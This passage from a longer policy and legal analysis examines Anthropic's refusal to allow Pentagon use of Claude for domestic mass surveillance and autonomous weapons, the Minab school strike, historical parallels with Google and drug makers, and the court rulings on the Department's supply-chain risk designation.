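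Someone who agrees with Williams can think Anthropic was right to refuse even if its refusal made no difference. But the argument is less convincing for a company than for George, because a company has no conscience to protect, although its employees do. Some of them might have resigned if Anthropic had agreed.

People who care mainly about consequences have to judge Anthropic's refusal by what replaced Claude. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude would cause 20 wrongful deaths in some role and a rival's model would cause 30. If the Department will use the rival's model anyway, Anthropic's refusal leads to ten more wrongful deaths. If the rival's model would in fact cause fewer deaths than Claude, or the Department gives up on using AI in that role, refusal saves lives.

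However, Anthropic's refusal probably did influence a rival's terms, contrary to what the critics assume. OpenAI tightened its own terms on surveillance after a public backlash that the refusal had helped to set off. OpenAI's qualifications make it hard to say how much protection anyone gained.

### Protecting democratic values where the law lags

Amodei developed this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay he published on 26 January. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

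Of the two restricted uses, he considered mass surveillance of a country's own people always illegitimate. He thought fully autonomous weapons could legitimately help defend democracies, but he worried that they might let a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation. If a president orders troops to fire on a crowd, some may refuse, but drones would carry out the order. His February statement shows a trace of the same concern, as he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the judgment that professional troops show every day.

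The argument has three premises. Some uses of AI weaken the means by which citizens control their government. The law does not yet forbid these uses, such as buying and analyzing personal data. And the damage may be hard to undo, because a government that can watch and frighten its opponents can also keep them from changing the law. A developer should therefore refuse to help with these uses until the law forbids them.

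If the premises are right, they justify restricting a use even when the model works perfectly, since better surveillance software would be worse for the people under surveillance. They also support some check after delivery, because the abuse would be secret. An independent inspector would be a better choice than the company to carry out that check.

The objection that a private firm answers to no voters is strongest here, because the firm is claiming to know what democracy needs. Amodei partly conceded this objection in his essay, which lists AI companies among those that might abuse powerful AI. Anthropic's legal form answers it only slightly. As a public-benefit corporation, Anthropic is meant under Delaware law to operate responsibly and produce a public benefit, but only its larger stockholders can sue to enforce that duty.

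Still, a company that refuses to help is not governing anyone, because the government keeps all its powers and can turn to other vendors, employ its own engineers or ask Congress for a law. The strength of this reply depends on how many suppliers there are. While Claude was the only advanced model authorized for classified use, Anthropic's terms came close to setting policy for all of the Department's classified work. By late 2026 they determined only what the Department could do with Claude.

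The argument that the law has failed to keep up also weakens once legislators act. If Congress allowed AI analysis of purchased records with a judge's approval, Anthropic could no longer make that argument, though it could still refuse the work as a seller or on grounds of conscience.

### The school strike in Minab

Anthropic forbids its model to choose targets by itself but lets it help people choose them. Many critics find this distinction arbitrary and point to events on the first day of the war with Iran.

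On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database.

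The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven platform, expecting Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those units reviewed the site. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

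Little is publicly known about Claude's part in this. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for target identification, among other things, during the strikes on Iran. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, reported that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". Neither article connects Claude to the school strike.

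Science Friday, a public radio program, cited New York Times reporting that US officials thought AI was probably not to blame for the Minab school strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

Asking Claude does not help establish what part it played, because a language model can produce fluent regret about an event without having any record of its own role. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* describes a reply in which the model called its use in targeting "genuinely troubling" but placed the school in Tehran, hundreds of miles from the actual site in Minab.

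Amodei said in June that the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, although he did not know how the military had used it. According to Manson and Chang, he said the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know whether anyone had obeyed the principle if he did not know how the military had used the model.

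That objection is correct. Anthropic's terms do allow AI-assisted targeting if a person approves each strike, and Amodei may have meant only that. The unpublished inquiry would have to establish whether a person did so at Minab, with enough time and information to make a real decision. In October the retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but he was giving his opinion.

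The Next Web also called Anthropic's position "structurally contradictory", because the company refuses to support autonomous weapons while its model is part of the platform that Central Command used to hit 13,000 targets. How serious the contradiction is depends on which justification for refusing Anthropic relies on.

Anthropic's position is consistent if its refusal rests on democratic values. Bombing a foreign military, even badly, does not give a president a way to control Americans, and Anthropic never claimed to oppose war.

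If a developer's case for refusing rests on its knowledge of the model, the line it draws makes sense only if human reviewers catch a good share of the model's mistakes. Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but careful review would still be difficult at that pace. Experiments also suggest that people often defer to machines even when they have time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

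Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that the platform grew out of. He told a Stanford workshop that officers might use the time AI saves them to make more decisions rather than better ones. He also worried that adding Claude to Maven could weaken the role of human judgment.

The charge most weakens the case for refusing on grounds of moral responsibility. Anthropic could foresee that a model used to speed up targeting would sometimes help people hit the wrong target. An officer who makes the final decision takes on much of the blame, but by Anthropic's own reasoning about autonomous weapons, the supplier should still bear some of it. When Manson and Chang's interview turned to whether Amodei was comfortable with Claude helping to kill people more quickly, he said that a stronger military deters wars. He added, in words Hegseth could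 have used, "You basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers."

The line Anthropic drew has a practical justification. A vendor that set rules for how officers review targets, such as a minimum time for each one or a second source of intelligence, would be much more involved in operations than a vendor that bans one kind of weapon. It would also need to see classified records to check compliance. Anthropic chose a limit that it could state in a sentence and that required no supervision. This would not comfort anyone in Minab, but it makes the line less arbitrary than it looks.

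### The commercial benefit of refusing

Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Within two days of the break, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and some of OpenAI's customers announced that they were leaving. A cynic might conclude that the two restrictions were advertising. Michael makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic leaked the restrictions to the press because they sounded frightening.

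The refusal also cost Anthropic money. The company told the court that Hegseth had canceled its agreement worth up to $200 million, and the D.C. Circuit found in April that the company had documented potentially significant financial losses. Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure, which comes from the company itself, is right, it suggests that Anthropic sometimes puts policy before money.

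Nobody can add up these gains and losses with any confidence, and Anthropic's leaders could not have known the total in February. Their motive matters less for some grounds for refusal than for others. Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon does not depend on what Anthropic earns by refusing, and a seller may decline a sale for purely commercial reasons. But a company that claims to be protecting democracy is asking for trust, and it is harder to trust if it profits from a public quarrel. A vendor with a large consumer business could even prefer the quarrel to a quiet compromise that would restrain the military more. Publishing the tests behind a restriction would help, because outsiders could then judge the restriction without judging the company.

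### Google and Project Maven

Anthropic was not the first AI company to refuse this kind of work. In 2017 Google agreed to supply Project Maven with software that would pick out objects in drone footage for human analysts. When the contract became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen employees resigned.

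In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Pichai then published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. He said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

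The employees mostly appealed to moral responsibility, while Google relied on its freedom to decline. It let a contract expire and did not try to control what the Pentagon did next. This is the mildest form of refusal. Some officials were angry, but hardly anyone disputed Google's right to refuse in this way.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven failed to change what the military did. Other companies took over the work, and Palantir built Maven into a platform with a contract that The Next Web puts at $1.3 billion. The software that Google's employees objected to only labeled objects in video, while its successor helps generate and rank targets.

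By its own account, Google kept its technology out of weapons work for some years, which is all Williams would have asked of George. In February 2025 it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI. By May 2026 Google had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

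A vendor's public pledge therefore lasts only as long as the vendor wants it to. Google needed no customer's consent to drop its pledge, and it could have waived a usage restriction in the same way. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's two restrictions will protect the public for decades.

### Drug makers and executions

For more than a decade, pharmaceutical companies have refused to let American prisons use their drugs in executions. Their experience is closer to Anthropic's than Google's is, because most of them kept selling the drugs and tried to block one use. They were also refusing a government that was acting legally.

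Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, planned to produce it at a plant in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug, so hospitals lost their supply along with prisons.

States then turned to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use for severe epilepsy. That July, its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began selling the drug through a single distributor, refused orders from prisons in states that carry out executions, and made other buyers promise in writing not to resell it. Patients could still get the drug. Pfizer adopted similar controls in 2016, closing the last open-market source of approved drugs used in executions.

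The controls mostly worked on the makers' own products. One company was even able to intervene after delivery. In July 2018, hours before an execution, Alvogen persuaded a Nevada judge to block the use of its sedative midazolam, arguing that the state had obtained the drug by concealing its purpose. Alvogen could do this because the drug was still in a prison storeroom, the execution date was public and a court was willing to act. Anthropic would have none of those advantages if the Department secretly broke a restriction.

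The effect on executions is harder to judge. The number in the United States fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, but it had been falling since 1999 for other reasons. South Carolina carried out none between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get lethal injection drugs.

Other states found substitutes. Texas bought pentobarbital from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and many states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. Several used midazolam, which is less suited to the purpose. In 2014, Arizona took almost two hours to kill Joseph Wood with a combination that included the drug. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and in 2025 the number of executions nationwide rose above 40.

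The drug makers' refusals delayed some executions and probably made others crueler and more secret. A consequentialist would have to weigh the delays against the added cruelty and secrecy, but a company that only wanted to keep its medicines from killing people mostly succeeded. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a worse model under secret terms, Anthropic would be in much the same position as Lundbeck.

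The drug makers had a stronger case than Anthropic in one respect. They designed their drugs to heal people, objected to their use in executions, and sold no other product for that purpose. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security agencies and sells it for intelligence work and operational planning, so its objection has to be much more specific.

### Who supported Anthropic, and on what ground

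Many groups filed court briefs supporting Anthropic, but much of that support was for the right to refuse, or only against how the government punished refusal. The briefs therefore don't show wide agreement with the two restrictions.

Employees of OpenAI and Google defended both the right to refuse and the restrictions. In an open letter, they asked their companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. A smaller group then filed a brief in their personal capacities, arguing that until public law governs these uses, the limits that developers write into contracts and build into models are an important safeguard. These employees know how such models fail, and because they build competing products, they have no obvious gain from Anthropic's success.

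A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists also defended the restrictions themselves, mainly on grounds of moral responsibility. The ACLU and CDT argued at length that the concern about surveillance was justified, though they had questions about where Anthropic drew its line.

Retired senior officers and former service secretaries focused on the rule of law and the danger to troops of suddenly removing a tool they relied on in wartime. An officer can share both concerns and still think Claude should be available for any lawful purpose.

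The trade associations took the narrowest position. TechNet and three other technology groups told the D.C. Circuit that the Department had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security. They did not argue that the restrictions on weapons or surveillance were right, and most of their argument would apply to a dispute over any software license. Many of their members sell to the government on their own terms and build products with Claude, and TechNet reported that some would need at least six months to replace it.

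Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the full D.C. Circuit on 20 October to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk, they included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. Most of their arguments concerned the order in which the Department made and justified its decision, retaliation for speech, and the harm from losing access to advanced models.

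They went a little further than the trade associations by defending safeguards in general. They wrote that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". But in MeriTalk's account, they did not argue that these two safeguards were the right ones. Some of them had helped to run the agencies that would use the technology, and the group may well have disagreed about whether these two were right.

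## Replacing, compelling or punishing a supplier that refuses

When a supplier refuses a contract term, the government can buy from someone else, try to force the supplier to deliver anyway, or shut it out of other customers' business as well. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened both to force Anthropic to deliver and to shut it out, and three days later he chose to shut it out.

### Buying from someone else

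Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Department may replace Anthropic. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private buyer, which can decide whom it deals with and on what terms. When Lin blocked the government's measures in March, she expressly left the Department free to move to other AI providers. The Department could end Anthropic's agreement, let it expire, or tell Palantir and other contractors to use a different model for the Department's work.

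The Constitution limits the reasons for which the government can drop a contractor. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler claimed that he had lost his county contract because he criticized the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Department could therefore drop Anthropic for refusing to permit "all lawful uses", but generally not for publishing an essay.

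According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyers would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

### What the Defense Production Act lets the government order

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has renewed it many times. Its main compulsory power lets the President require a company to accept defense orders, if he finds it capable of filling them, and to fill them before its other work. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these priority orders a year. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

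The act originally let the government requisition property too, but that power lapsed in 1953, so Hegseth could not have used it to seize Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The government could most easily have defended an order for the existing Claude Gov without its usage policy, because Anthropic had already built the model and it would have needed no changes. The government could argue that a power to make companies accept contracts must include some power over the terms, since otherwise any company could avoid a contract by setting impossible conditions.

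The Commerce Department's rules for carrying out the act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, as long as the supplier does not discriminate among customers. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, since it says it has never offered anyone a model without a usage policy. But it had already relaxed the policy for the Pentagon, which makes the remaining restrictions look more negotiable. The Commerce Department can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that the power to decide who gets a product first does not include the power to change the terms of sale. No court appears to have decided that question for software.

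An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude trained not to refuse would arguably be a new product. The government could cite March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company did not normally sell. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm, so the order did not test whether the act can force an unwilling company to create a new product.

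Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat the design of a model's answers as speech. Apple made a similar compelled-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted a court to make the company write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so the courts never settled the issue.

### Calling a supplier both essential and dangerous

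Lin treated Hegseth's threat to use the act as evidence against the government. Invoking it would have required him to claim that Anthropic was essential to national security, but days later he designated the company a threat to national security. She also noted that from April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Her ruling cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

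These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable. A government most wants legal power over a supplier when it is both. Hegseth and Trump expected Anthropic to keep serving the Department during the six-month phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Since Anthropic could not access the installed model, it made some sense for the Department to keep using the model while looking for a replacement.

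The argument is weaker for new models. By the summer, the government's lawyers were relying on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivery. Compelling an unwilling company to train new versions would increase that risk. The Department would also find it hard to tell sabotage from ordinary bad work.

### Exclusion beyond the contract

Trump's order of 27 February applied to agencies with no military role. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" covered even military contractors' business unrelated to defense. The formal designations that followed covered only the Department's systems and its contractors' work on them.

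To see how much the scope matters, suppose a software company sells $100 million a year to the Department, $300 million to contractors for defense work, and $2 billion to the same contractors for their other business. If the Department stops buying, the company loses $100 million. If the Department also bars contractors from using the company's products in defense work, the loss is $400 million. Under an order like Hegseth's, the company would lose $2.4 billion, most of it from contractors that had not objected to its terms.

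Anthropic stood to lose far more than its $200 million agreement with the Department. It told the California court that the measures, if fully restored, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This estimate comes from a company suing the government, but the government did not rebut it.

The Department could have kept Claude out of its work by milder means, such as writing a ban on Claude into its contracts with Palantir and others. The government argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But one rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not have covered the standard version of Claude.

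### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin held that the government had gone well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying and had made a public example of Anthropic to deter other companies. She considered this an exercise of sovereign power, so she did not apply the contractor test from *Umbehr*, which is more lenient toward the government. She thought Anthropic would win under that test too.

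She found much of her evidence of retaliation in the government's statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The record contained no complaints about Anthropic's trustworthiness before the negotiations became public, and the government acted the day after Amodei's statement.

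The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. The best evidence for this is Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted a contract term and came two days before Amodei's statement. Lin noted that the dispute was already in the press by then. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before making the formal findings made little sense except as a way to make an example of a critic. Her explanation accounts well for the insults and the breadth of the orders, but less well for the ultimatum.

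Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Except in an emergency, the government must normally give an American company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and barring it from competing for federal work, but Anthropic got neither. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael wrongly assumed in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have corrected him.

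Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had misused 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read these words as referring to covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

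Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Hegseth also excluded Anthropic under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does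 it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favor because national security was involved. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a violation of its terms. The statement attributed to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Lin's account, in which an Anthropic executive only asked about a use of Claude.

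Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic argued that the label had damaged its reputation more than an ordinary termination would. The majority was skeptical. It noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, and it thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatizing.

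The majority held that a chance to respond afterwards satisfied due process. The government needed to act quickly, and the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic responded, but the Department did not change its findings.

The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Department had acted against its interests, but found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. The Department had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. The majority concluded that the Department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. In April, when the same three judges declined to suspend the exclusion, they had called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it, as quoted in The Volokh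 Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception because the phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Under a broader reading, she argued, those references to hostile conduct would have almost no purpose. She warned that the government could use the majority's reading against any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

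The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "adversary" in the older one. But every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so the majority's definition covers nearly all of them. The limits on the power must then come from the statute's other conditions, which require that the exclusion be necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available. The majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on those conditions too.

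### How both rulings can stand

| Question | Lin, on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, because of the urgency |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

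The two courts do not conflict on the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked the bad motive § 3252 requires.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Hegseth made both determinations on 3 March, in the same dispute, but the courts reached opposite conclusions about his motive. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the strongest evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713. Because of that difference, both judgments can be in effect at once, but their accounts of Hegseth's motive still conflict.

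For now, other agencies may use Claude, and a defense contractor may use it for business unrelated to the Department. In practice, the ban's limits are unclear. National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting system that indirectly supports a defense contract, or Claude inside another company's software. Some contractors may find it simpler to drop Anthropic entirely. If many do, that will bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

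The Department has added to the confusion by suggesting that Anthropic's products could not be on certain systems even outside contract work. By mid-October, according to Steptoe, it had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe thinks such a restriction may exceed the Department's authority.

### The appeals

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also says that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a response, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

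Anthropic's due process argument relies on the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions. A month before ruling against Anthropic, the court held in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* that the Department should have given a company notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision. The full court may want to explain why Anthropic was entitled to less process than that company.

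According to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The court had not ruled on the petition by early December.

In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from her August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

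### What other vendors can expect

Other vendors can still negotiate with the Department, as OpenAI did, but they now know that refusing a term can help justify excluding them. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The risk is greatest for a vendor whose product is already in many contractors' systems, because if it is excluded, it can lose those contractors as customers too.

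Lawyers for contractors have applied the majority's reasoning to more ordinary disputes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. A cloud company might also be considered a risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay. These examples stretch the ruling, since the government would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, but the majority required little evidence of that.

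Signing an "any lawful use" clause may not remove the danger either. Under the majority's definition of manipulation, the technical safeguards that OpenAI still controls could qualify as easily as Claude's training does. OpenAI is safer mainly because the Department is satisfied with it, and that could change.

The government answers that the case concerns one supplier that refused a term essential to national security. Companies remain free to criticize the Department, and the majority found that Anthropic's criticism was not the reason for its exclusion. The government also rarely uses the power, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Thayer adds that Lin gave too little weight to what the Department must be able to demand from an AI provider its missions depend on.

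This is a fair answer to a company that wants to sell directly to the Department on terms the Department rejects. It is less reassuring to a company that would happily give up the Department's business but sells to Boeing or Lockheed, because the Department can keep the company's product out of their defense work even if they accept the company's terms.
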